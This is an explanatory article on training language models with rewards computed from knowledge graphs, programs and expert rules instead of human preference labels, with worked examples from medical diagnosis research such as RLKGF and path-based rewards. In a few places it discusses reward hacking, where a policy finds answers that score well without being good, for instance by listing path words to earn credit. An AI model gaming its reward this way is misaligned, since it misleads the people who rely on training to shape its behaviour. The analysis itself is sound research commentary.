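# Rewards from knowledge graphs, programs and expert rules in place of human preference labels

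## What do preference labels do in training, and why look for substitutes?

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. It can then answer a question, but it may just as easily add three more questions, because many web pages do. Developers therefore train it further, usually in part with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question.

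When a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic or coding, it can also supply the reward. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most questions people ask have no such check, so developers usually learn the reward from *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a human or AI judge preferred. Training on a reward learned from people's labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that modern models are trained with RLHF alongside two other stages, RLVR and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Medicine and law have few expert labels, so researchers have begun to take the reward from knowledge that experts have already written down in knowledge graphs, programs, reference documents and rules.

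### How RLHF works

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue stories in a certain style and to summarise articles. The model had 774 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards, but their steps are still the basic method for training on human preferences.

The starting model first writes several answers to each question. For example, if the question is what might explain two days of fever and diarrhoea in a child, one answer might be enteritis, an inflammation of the intestine, and another migraine. A person then picks the better answer. Pairs are now standard, though Ziegler and colleagues offered four answers at a time. They asked for a choice instead of a score because, in early experiments, people could not score answers consistently on an absolute scale, and comparisons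 were almost as useful for training.

The next step turns the labels into a *reward model*, a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a question $x$ and an answer $y$. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

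Training minimises the average, over all labels, of the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives the enteritis answer 1.5 and the migraine answer 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers enteritis is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the scores back towards the judge's choice. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, because the formula uses only the difference.

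This loss has no term for whether an answer is true. The label records that the enteritis answer was preferred, but not whether that was for its diagnosis, its tone or its length. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

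$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If the policy is four times as likely as the starting model to give a particular answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is often called the KL penalty. The reward model learned from answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those. The policy can then find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

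With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the starting model's 86% of the time. They used 60,000 comparisons for summarisation, but the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers liked this, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and a reward model learns its labellers' shortcuts along with their judgement.

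Two algorithms for the last step recur throughout this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both work from the *advantage* of an answer, meaning how far its reward exceeds what one would expect for that question. PPO estimates the expected reward with a critic, a second network that learns alongside the policy. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets out, measures each reward against the rest of the group:

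$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both algorithms raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage, lower it for the others, and limit how far one update can change the policy. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the drift penalty affects the policy. Any substitute for preference labels therefore has to score a model's better answers above its worse ones, and being right on average does not guarantee this.

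### An AI labeller in the person's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to label preferences. The model receives the question, two answers and some instructions, and its choice becomes the label. The reward model and the optimisation stay the same. Some developers also drop the reward model and have a *judge model* score each answer directly during training.

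A labeller's judgements are limited by what it knows. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, had people mark them right or wrong, and compared those marks with the marks of five judge models. GPT-4o's agreement with the human marks was 0.46, where 1 is perfect, on questions it could answer itself, and 0.21 on questions it got wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped from 0.48 to 0.07. Adding a human-written reference answer to the prompt largely fixed the problem, raising GPT-4o's agreement to 0.67 on the questions it could not answer. One judge, Yi 1.5 34B, did about equally badly on both kinds of question. These models date from 2024, and current ones can answer far more questions, but they should show the same pattern on harder ones.

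A better labeller may also not make up for missing facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judge models check the same claims with and without the source text. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. A judge without the passages found no error in three runs. When given the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them contained a price range. The test is somewhat severe, since an "error" here means a conflict with a particular text, which general knowledge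 cannot reveal. A labeller has a better chance of catching an error about a textbook fact it has memorised.

Errors are harder to notice when the labeller and the policy share them. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that if both come from one family of models, the labeller may reward exactly the clinical errors that the whole family fails to recognise. Judge models can also accept vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean questions about statutes, the judge model agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time but often accepted generic answers that did not name the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

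Recent judge models do much better in medicine, but their performance varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight of them with physicians on five clinical tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on 91% of emergency-room items, compared with 88% agreement among physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28–30%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and a developer without expert labels can't know beforehand which tasks a model will judge poorly. The models' abstentions provide little warning. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong judges came close to individual physicians' agreement but seldom abstained.

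### Why expert labels are scarce

Experts could provide the labels, but the main difficulty is their time. For *ProMedical* (2026), Geng, Huang and colleagues hired ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, to compare pairs of medical answers. Each comparison took about 30 minutes and paid $4, and a third, senior physician settled disagreements. At that rate, the 60,000 comparisons behind the 2019 summariser would take one physician 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work, and cost $240,000 in fees. Simply choosing the better answer would be faster, because these physicians also checked each answer against detailed written criteria. Still, Geng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 rather than physicians to judge their 50,000-item training set. The physicians audited samples and labelled a test set of 795 items.

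Law looks similar. *JudgmentBench* (2026) recruited 51 lawyers and collected 1,530 pairwise preferences on 30 tasks, about 30 per lawyer. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal consultations, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour, compared with $7 for undergraduates. Each expert needed 15 hours just to sort 800 consultations into complete and underspecified ones. Rates elsewhere may be much higher, but even at these rates, many hours of expert work become expensive.

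Experts also disagree, so a single label is less conclusive than it seems. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Habitual strictness or leniency explained little of this. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split but explained only about 3% of the variance, so better questions would help only a little.

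The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on the borderline ones. This is a problem for RLHF because a policy's answers to the same question tend to be similar, and training depends on choosing between them. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary text, agreeing with one another only about 60% of the time when they labelled four-way comparisons themselves.

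Experts' scores sometimes differ widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces a Thai bar-exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces such splits to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. A written rule or a database would not reconcile them either, because whoever wrote it has already taken a side, and training then applies that choice consistently.

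### Knowledge graphs and UMLS

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) cite the lack of labels as their motive for *RLKGF*, which computes rewards for medical dialogue from a knowledge graph, without preference labels or a reward model. They assume that chains of facts in the graph can stand in for the reasoning a person uses to judge an answer.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as *triples* of the form head, relation, tail. A small one for the sick child might hold three:

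- rotavirus infection, causes, enteritis
- enteritis, causes, fever
- enteritis, causes, diarrhoea

A *path* is a chain of triples joined end to end, and each triple is one *hop*. Rotavirus infection is connected to fever in two hops, through enteritis. No path in this graph connects migraine to either symptom. That is some reason for a program to score the migraine answer lower, but a link can also be missing because nobody entered the fact.

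A parent may report "loose stools" and "a temperature", and a program must match these words to the graph entries *diarrhoea* and *fever* before it can look anything up. This matching is called *entity linking*. It can fail on a word like "cold", which may mean an infection or a sensation. If the program picks the wrong meaning, every later calculation starts from the wrong entry.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, is the largest collection of medical names and links. It combines many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs, and groups different names for the same thing under one concept. The May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). Having roughly five names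 per concept helps greatly with entity linking.

Turning UMLS into a graph for diagnosis still takes expert choices. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a version restricted to SNOMED CT concepts and 107 relations that physicians had selected as relevant to diagnosis. They used the program QuickUMLS to find medical concepts in notes on intensive-care patients, then followed every path of up to two hops from each concept. A path counted as positive if it ended at a diagnosis that physicians had recorded for the patient. This produced 27,535 training examples from 326 notes without anyone judging the paths by hand, although people had earlier built the vocabularies, chosen the relations and recorded the diagnoses.

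### What each source compares an answer with

A preference label compares two answers, while its substitutes compare an answer with an outside source that must be correct and complete enough to judge it. These sources can be incomplete far more often than they are incorrect. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against reference answers produced 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the reference answers were incomplete.

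| Source of the reward | What it compares the answer with | What must be true for the comparison to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Triples and paths between the things that the question and the answer name | Entity linking finds the right entries; the triples are correct; the relevant facts are in the graph |
| Program | A known result, a test or a required format | The check covers what makes an answer good, and bad answers cannot pass it |
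| Reference document | Statements in a trusted text, such as a guideline or a model answer | The text is correct, up to date and complete enough to allow for other right answers |
| Expert rule | Criteria or a formula that an expert wrote | The rule fits the case, and the program or judge model applies it as the expert meant |

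## How can a knowledge graph score an answer on its own?

A knowledge graph can be used to reward an answer by comparing it with a correct one. In the training of *Kongzi* (2025), a language model for history, a program extracts one small graph from the policy's answer and another from the reference answer. It turns each graph into a list of numbers and uses the similarity of the two lists as a reward for factual accuracy. This method requires a reference answer to every training question. Yan and colleagues' RLKGF (reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback) avoids that requirement by computing the reward from the symptoms in the question, the disease in the answer and a medical graph.

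The policy selects one disease from a fixed list based on the symptoms a patient reports. Every triple in the graph has the form (disease, causes, symptom), so a path from one symptom to another always passes through a disease.

### Computing the reward

A program first finds the question's symptoms in the graph. It then cuts out a subgraph with every disease that can cause at least one of them, along with all the other symptoms of those diseases. Suppose a child has a fever and diarrhoea, and the cut leaves five triples:

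- enteritis, causes, fever
- enteritis, causes, vomiting
- enteritis, causes, diarrhoea
- rhinitis, causes, fever
- rhinitis, causes, nasal obstruction

Diseases that cause neither fever nor diarrhoea have dropped out, and the program now scores the two that remain, in two ways.

The first score comes from a *random walk with restart*. A walker starts at one of the patient's symptoms. At each step the walker follows a randomly chosen link with probability $c$, and otherwise jumps back to the start. The share of time the walker spends at a disease in the long run measures how strongly the graph ties that disease to the symptom. To find these shares, the program repeats the update

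$$w_i \leftarrow c\,M\,w_i + (1-c)\,e_i$$

until the numbers settle. Here $w_i$ lists the shares for a walk from symptom $i$, each column of the matrix $M$ holds the probabilities of moving from one entry to its neighbours, and $e_i$ is 1 at the starting symptom and 0 elsewhere. Yan and colleagues set $c$ to 0.7, so the walker takes about 2.3 steps on average between returns. Their list of settings calls $c$ the restart probability, but in their formula it is the probability of walking on.

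If the walker chooses among the links at each entry with equal probability, the toy graph gives these weights:

| Start of the walk | Weight of enteritis | Weight of rhinitis |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.218 | 0.194 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.365 | 0.047 |

A walk starting from diarrhoea clearly favours enteritis, since the walker can reach rhinitis only through enteritis and then fever. Fever barely separates the two diseases, as one would hope, but enteritis scores slightly higher because two of its symptoms, vomiting and diarrhoea, connect only to enteritis. A walker that moves to either one has to return to it. Other things being equal, a disease with more recorded symptoms therefore gets a small advantage from every symptom it shares.

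The second score comes from a *graph convolutional network* (GCN), a neural network that mixes the features of neighbouring entries. Each entry starts with a list of 100 numbers. A layer of the network replaces them with a weighted mix of the entry's own numbers and its neighbours', so two layers carry information across two hops:

$$Z = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\hat{B}\,\operatorname{ReLU}(\hat{B} X W_0)\,W_1\big), \qquad \hat{B} = D^{-1/2}(B+I)\,D^{-1/2}$$

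The matrix $X$ holds the starting features and $B$ records which entries share a link. Adding the identity matrix $I$ makes each entry its own neighbour, and $D$ counts the neighbours, which keeps well-connected entries from dominating. $W_0$ and $W_1$ are weights that the network has to learn, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The score for a symptom $s$ and a disease $d$ is the cosine similarity of their final features, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction:

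$$S(s,d) = \frac{Z_s \cdot Z_d}{\lVert Z_s\rVert\,\lVert Z_d\rVert}$$

This score can differ from the walk's, as a simplified version shows. In it, every entry in the toy graph has one feature of its own, the weights change nothing, and there is no final softmax. Diarrhoea has a similarity of 0.90 to enteritis and 0.17 to rhinitis, much as before. For fever the order reverses, with 0.73 for enteritis and 0.83 for rhinitis, because fever is one of two symptoms of rhinitis but one of three symptoms of enteritis.

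The paper does not specify what data the GCN was trained on. If it was trained on diagnosed cases, the reward would depend on labels, which it is supposed to do without.

A softmax turns each set of scores into shares that add up to 1 across the diseases. With $R_p$ for the shares from the walk and $R_s$ for those from the GCN, the reward is

$$R = \mu R_s + (1-\mu) R_p$$

Yan and colleagues describe $\mu$ as learnable but found that a small fixed value worked better, so most of the reward comes from the walk. They do not give that value, the temperature of the softmax (which controls how sharply it favours the top score) or the rule for combining several symptoms. If we average over the two symptoms and set both $\mu$ and the temperature to 0.1, "enteritis" earns about 0.86 and "rhinitis" about 0.14. At a temperature of 1 they would earn 0.55 and 0.45, so the reward would separate the two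 answers much less clearly.

The policy then trains on this reward with PPO, which maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(qA,\ \operatorname{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big], \qquad q = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $A$ is the advantage of answer $y$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before the update. The formula has no KL penalty, so it limits each update but not the total drift from the starting model. A language model writes the answers, but none judges them.

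### Gains over an AI labeller

Yan and colleagues tested the method on four Chinese diagnosis datasets. MZ covers four common diseases and DXY covers five, both using cases from online consultations. GMD covers 12 diseases from hospital records. The team built the fourth dataset, MED-D, from unpublished hospital records so that the cases were unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. It has 20 diseases, 351 symptoms and 3,992 cases.

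For the three public datasets, a template turns a list of standard symptom names into a question. For MED-D, a model extracted the symptoms and people then matched them to standard terms by hand. The experiments therefore do not test entity linking on patients' own words, which a deployed system would need.

The team used the graph reward to train seven open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models with RLAIF, using preference labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The graph reward produced better results for all seven models on all four datasets. The reported mean gains are 5.67 percentage points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY, 8.38 on MZ and 1.21 on MED-D, although the paper's individual MED-D scores average to a gain of 2.12.

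Single models account for about half of the total gain on two of the datasets. On DXY, Qwen1.5-4B scored 40% before training, 31% with AI labels and 69% with the graph reward. Without this model, the mean gain falls to 6.3 points. On MZ, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 3% with AI labels and 32% with the graph reward, and without it the mean gain is 4.9 points. This model often failed to name any disease on the list, so much of its improvement may come from following the instructions. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced MZ, reports 200 cases of infantile diarrhoea among 710, so always giving that diagnosis would be right about 28% of the time.

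Using Qwen2.5-72B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the labeller closes most of the largest gap, raising Qwen1.5-4B's RLAIF score on DXY to 62%. Yan and colleagues tried three labellers on five of the models and the three public datasets. Even against the labeller with the best test score for each model and dataset, the graph reward wins 14 of the 15 comparisons, with mean gains of 3.6 points on GMD, 5.2 on DXY and 5.1 on MZ. These gains are smaller than the headline figures but more convincing, because choosing labellers by test score favours RLAIF.

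The test sets are small. The DXY scores are consistent with a test set of about 100 cases, so one patient changes the score by about a percentage point, and the paper gives no error bars. The graph reward scores higher in almost every comparison, which is better evidence for it than the size of any one gap.

The two methods also used different information. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers without the graph's triples, although it diagnosed 76% of the DXY cases correctly with the relevant triples in its prompt and only 43% without them. Having it label the answers with the triples would test whether the graph works better as a reward formula or as a source of facts, but the paper reports no such run. A current model would probably also have more knowledge of common diseases than GPT-4o-mini did.

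Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, suggest that the details of the formula matter less than the graph. Dropping the walk lowered mean accuracy by 1.73 points on GMD, 1.67 on DXY and 2.28 on MZ. Dropping the GCN lowered it by 1.76, 1.49 and 2.65. By these figures, the walk matters more than the GCN only on DXY, and by less than 0.2 points, although Yan and colleagues conclude that structure generally matters more than semantic similarity. Some models improved when a part was removed, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gained 4.5 points on MZ without the walk. Either score alone keeps most of the advantage over AI labels, presumably because both mainly reflect which diseases share the most links with the patient's symptoms.

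### Diagnosing with the graph alone

The same formula can make a diagnosis without a language model, by choosing the disease with the highest reward. This procedure beat every model that Yan and colleagues trained on the reward. The table gives its accuracy in per cent and the mean accuracy of the seven language models under each treatment, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | GMD | DXY | MZ | MED-D |
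|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.8 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| RLAIF with GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 | 22.5 |
| RLKGF | 53.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 24.6 |
| SFT on the correct diagnoses | 67.0 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 39.9 |
| Graph's top disease, no language model | 79.1 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

The best of the seven, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 71%, 73%, 63% and 38% with the graph reward. On MED-D, it scored more than 40 points below the formula used to train it.

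Part of the explanation may be that the gaps between the scores shrink as the number of candidate diseases grows, as Yan and colleagues observed. With 20 diseases, the right answer may earn only slightly more than a wrong one, which leaves PPO little to learn from. MED-D questions also list about 18 symptoms each, compared with about 5 in the other datasets. Finally, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces, and these models rarely named the right disease on MED-D to begin with.

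Other small programs do well on these datasets too. Liu, Wei and colleagues got 71% on MZ with a support vector machine, a classifier much smaller than a language model, when it received all the symptoms. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached 82% on GMD, 85% on DXY and 76% on MZ in *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"* with a program built around a Bayesian network, a table of probabilities linking diseases and symptoms. Their program had the harder job of asking about symptoms the patient had not yet mentioned. Both systems learned from diagnosed cases.

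A developer who only wants the name of a disease from a list of symptoms would thus do better to query the graph directly. Training has to be justified by other things a language model can do, such as understanding a patient's own words or answering without a graph. RLKGF partly succeeded in transferring knowledge from a graph to a language model through a reward. On DXY, the models' average accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, while the graph's own diagnoses were right 83% of the time.

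### Where the graph came from

The meaning of these scores depends on what went into the graph. Yan and colleagues write that it contains all the symptom and disease entities in the dataset. It follows a standard from Li, Yuan and colleagues' *Quality-Controllable automatic construction method of Chinese knowledge graph for medical decision-making applications* (2025), which describes an automated method they used to build a general medical graph with about 3.2 million triples. The standard explains the format of Yan and colleagues' graph but not where its links came from.

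The clearest evidence comes from a separate experiment on DXY, where Yan and colleagues use all the disease–symptom triples in DXY as the reference and describe the graph behind their main results as complete. The main graph therefore seems to contain every link in the dataset. Because DXY is a collection of patient cases, its triples most likely record which symptoms occurred with which diagnosis.

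Others had already built graphs from these datasets in this way. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced DXY in *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* and calculated the weights between diseases and symptoms from the dataset's statistics. Liu, Cheng and colleagues linked a disease and a symptom if they occurred together more often than a set threshold.

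The triples that Yan and colleagues print also seem to come from counting cases. One GMD subgraph gives eight diseases as causes of throat discomfort, including coronary heart disease, dermatitis and enteritis. A textbook is unlikely to list throat discomfort as a symptom of heart disease, but some heart patients will also have a sore throat, and a program that counts co-occurrences would add the link.

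If the graph came from the cases, the reward contains doctors' diagnoses. The method still uses no preference labels, but it does use the same diagnoses that SFT learns from, which the AI labeller did not have. The gain over RLAIF would then come partly from better information about these particular patients.

The paper does not say whether the graph left out the test cases. If it included them, a test patient could supply the link that gives away the answer. Suppose one rhinitis patient in the test set has a nosebleed and no other patient in the dataset does. The graph then contains "rhinitis, causes, nosebleed", and every walk from nosebleed goes straight to rhinitis. This would inflate the accuracy of the graph's own diagnoses more than that of the trained models, which answer the test questions without the graph and learn about it only through rewards on training questions. Testing on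 MED-D does not settle the matter, because its records are unpublished, which keeps them out of a model's pretraining data but not out of a graph built from them. Accuracy on DXY was 52% with the independent graph of Li and colleagues, which lacked about half of the reference triples.

### Compared with SFT and prompting

Since the graph probably contains the diagnoses, SFT on those diagnoses is a fairer comparison for the graph reward than an AI labeller. SFT beat the graph reward for all seven models on the two large datasets, GMD and MED-D. On the smaller datasets, the graph reward was ahead for four of the seven models on DXY and five on MZ. The results also differed widely between models. On DXY, InternLM2-1.8B reached 78% with SFT and 43% with the graph reward, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 50% with SFT and 73% with the graph reward.

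Yan and colleagues write that their method consistently reaches about 70% of SFT's performance, but on MED-D only two of the seven models do, and InternLM2.5-1.8B reaches 43%.

The graph reward's best result is on transfer between datasets. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.453 on DXY without training, 0.612 after training on GMD with the graph reward, and 0.368 after SFT on GMD. The graph-trained model thus kept more than half of the improvement that training on DXY itself would have brought. One possible reason is that SFT pushes a model towards one fixed answer per case, and so towards GMD's list of diseases, while the graph reward also gives partial credit to other plausible diseases. The comparison covers only one model and one direction of transfer, so it needs repeating, but for someone with a graph and few cases of their own, it is the most important result.

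A developer can also put the relevant triples into the prompt, without training. Averaged over the seven models, this gave 46% on GMD, 41% on DXY and 32% on MZ, less than the graph reward achieved. The results differed between stronger and weaker models. Qwen2.5-3B did better with the triples than with graph training on both MZ (66% against 63%) and MED-D (47% against 38%). InternLM2-1.8B fell from 20% to 6% on MZ when it received them, probably because it could not use a long list of facts. The format also mattered, as GPT-4o-mini dropped from 76% to 58% on DXY when the team rewrote the triples as ordinary text.

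Combining a graph reward with other methods helps. On GMD, models trained on the graph reward averaged 53%, and 61% when they also had the triples in the prompt, though SFT alone averaged 67%. Thoi, Tran and colleagues (2026) combined SFT with a graph reward. They first trained small models on correct diagnoses and on wrong ones chosen because they are easy to confuse with the correct ones, then applied a reward based on the links between symptoms and diseases. They report that this beat reinforcement learning alone on DXY, GMD and MED-D, and say that reinforcement learning alone usually explores poorly and uses samples inefficiently. If a model already names the right disease fairly often, the reward has correct answers to reinforce.

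### What the reward leaves out

RLKGF's reward depends only on the disease an answer names, though a parent with a sick child usually wants more than that. An answer that names enteritis and advises plenty of fluids earns the same reward as one that names enteritis and recommends an antibiotic the child does not need. False explanations and garbled writing do not lower the reward either, as long as the answer still names the disease. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback mainly concerns entities and has little to do with fluency. The problem does not show in their experiments because they prompt the model not to explain itself. A policy that wrote full answers could get worse at explaining and advising without losing any reward.

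The formulas also leave out much of the information in the question. The prompts list symptoms that the patient does not have, which doctors use to rule diseases out, but neither the walk nor the GCN has a term for them. The triples also omit the patient's age and the length of the illness. The reward does not weight mistakes by how dangerous they are. In one published case, a patient had a cough, a blocked nose, a runny nose, throat discomfort and a fever. The trained model answered rhinitis, but the doctor had diagnosed pneumonia, which the graph links to all five symptoms.

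The reward never compares the answer with a doctor's diagnosis of the same patient. When the graph ranks the wrong disease first, training pushes the policy towards that disease. Based on the accuracy of the graph's own choices, this happens in 17% of cases on DXY and 32% on MZ. *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung disease, addresses this by adding a score from 0 to 5 for agreement with the reference diagnosis. This makes the reward more accurate, but it requires a known diagnosis for every training case. The rest of its reward checks the model's reasoning against a graph. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) also rewards reasoning, using signals from the graph's paths.

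## How can a knowledge graph reward the reasoning behind an answer?

RLKGF uses an *outcome reward*, which scores only the final answer. A policy can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and on a question with four options it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. A *process reward* scores the reasoning that leads to the answer. In mathematics, people have marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, but this takes even more expert time than choosing between two answers. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha replace these marks with paths through a medical graph. They assume that a good explanation will mention the facts on the path from the question to its answer.

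### Training on questions built from paths

The graph is based on UMLS. A language model turns each path into a multiple-choice question with a correct answer and a worked explanation. The path "rotavirus infection, causes, enteritis; enteritis, causes, fever" might become a question about a feverish child with a positive rotavirus test. The path is stored with the question, so the training program has a list of the facts behind the answer.

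The policy first learns to imitate the explanations and answers for 19,660 questions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). GRPO then uses the reward to train it on another 5,000. All the training questions come from paths of one to three hops. The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops and covers 15 disease categories.

Kansal and Jha also tried GRPO without SFT. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 64.98% to 70.18% at best. SFT alone reached 70.86%.

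### Computing the reward

The reward is the sum of a term for the answer and a term for the reasoning. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The second term is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \phi \cdot \min\big(1.2\,c + 0.3\,h,\ 1.5\big), \qquad c = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

where $T(P)$ is the set of words that name the entities on the path and $T(r)$ is the set of words in the reasoning. The *coverage* $c$ is therefore the share of the path's words that the reasoning mentions. The bonus $h$ is 1 if at least two of them appear and 0 otherwise, and the factor $\phi$ lowers the reward for repetitive text.

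The rotavirus path has four such words: rotavirus, infection, enteritis and fever. Without any repetition, the rewards are:

| Path words mentioned | Path term | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer that mentions all four words gets a higher reward than a right answer that mentions only one. The cap of 1.5 never takes effect because full coverage gives exactly 1.5.

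This formula ignores relations and their order. "Enteritis does not cause fever" gets the same reward as "enteritis causes fever", and a policy could get the reward by listing likely words. A correct explanation loses credit if it uses "high temperature" instead of "fever".

The algorithm in the paper's appendix is stricter: a program extracts triples from the reasoning and checks them against the path. That would catch a reversed or false relation, but extracting triples from free text usually requires another language model. Kansal and Jha probably used the word-matching formula, since the constants belong to it. If so, no language model judges anything while the policy trains, although one wrote the questions.

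The reward also requires a known path for every question, which questions built from the graph have but patients' questions do not. RLKGF does not need a known path.

### Results on longer paths

The main experiment used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. SFT on all 24,660 questions gave an accuracy of 75.95%, and SFT followed by GRPO gave 83.62%. Both models trained on the same questions, so the 7.7-percentage-point gain comes from the training method.

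The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although neither kind appeared in training. Kansal and Jha conclude that the policy learned to combine facts into longer chains. However, of these two gains, only the five-hop one is larger than the average gain over the whole test.

The number of hops is also a poor measure of difficulty. The final model scored 89.33% on five-hop questions, more than its overall score, but 56.75% on the questions rated hardest. One published five-hop question suggests why, since answering it takes only one fact about steroids. The question is what doctors should consider most when treating a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, to help her regain muscle. The path includes brain tumours, the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide, pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The model gives the correct answer, that some steroids can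 cause birth defects, without mentioning brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Its response also includes the false claim that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, which a word-matching reward would not penalise.

The two stages also differ in that SFT changed only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), while GRPO changed all the model's weights. When GRPO could change only the added weights, the 8B model scored 66.75%, worse than SFT alone. Updating all the weights therefore seems to matter, and some of GRPO's gain over SFT might come from that rather than from the reward. An SFT run that updates all the weights would test this, but Kansal and Jha do not report one.

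### How much does the path term add?

Only the experiments on the 8B model compare different rewards:

| Training of the 8B model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.86 |
| SFT, then path term only | 79.29 |
| SFT, then answer term only (1 or 0) | 79.46 |
| SFT, then answer term only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54 |
| SFT, then path term and answer term (1 or 0) | 68.03 |
| SFT, then all rewards tried | 55.21 |
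| SFT, then path term and answer term (0.1 or −1) | 82.20 |

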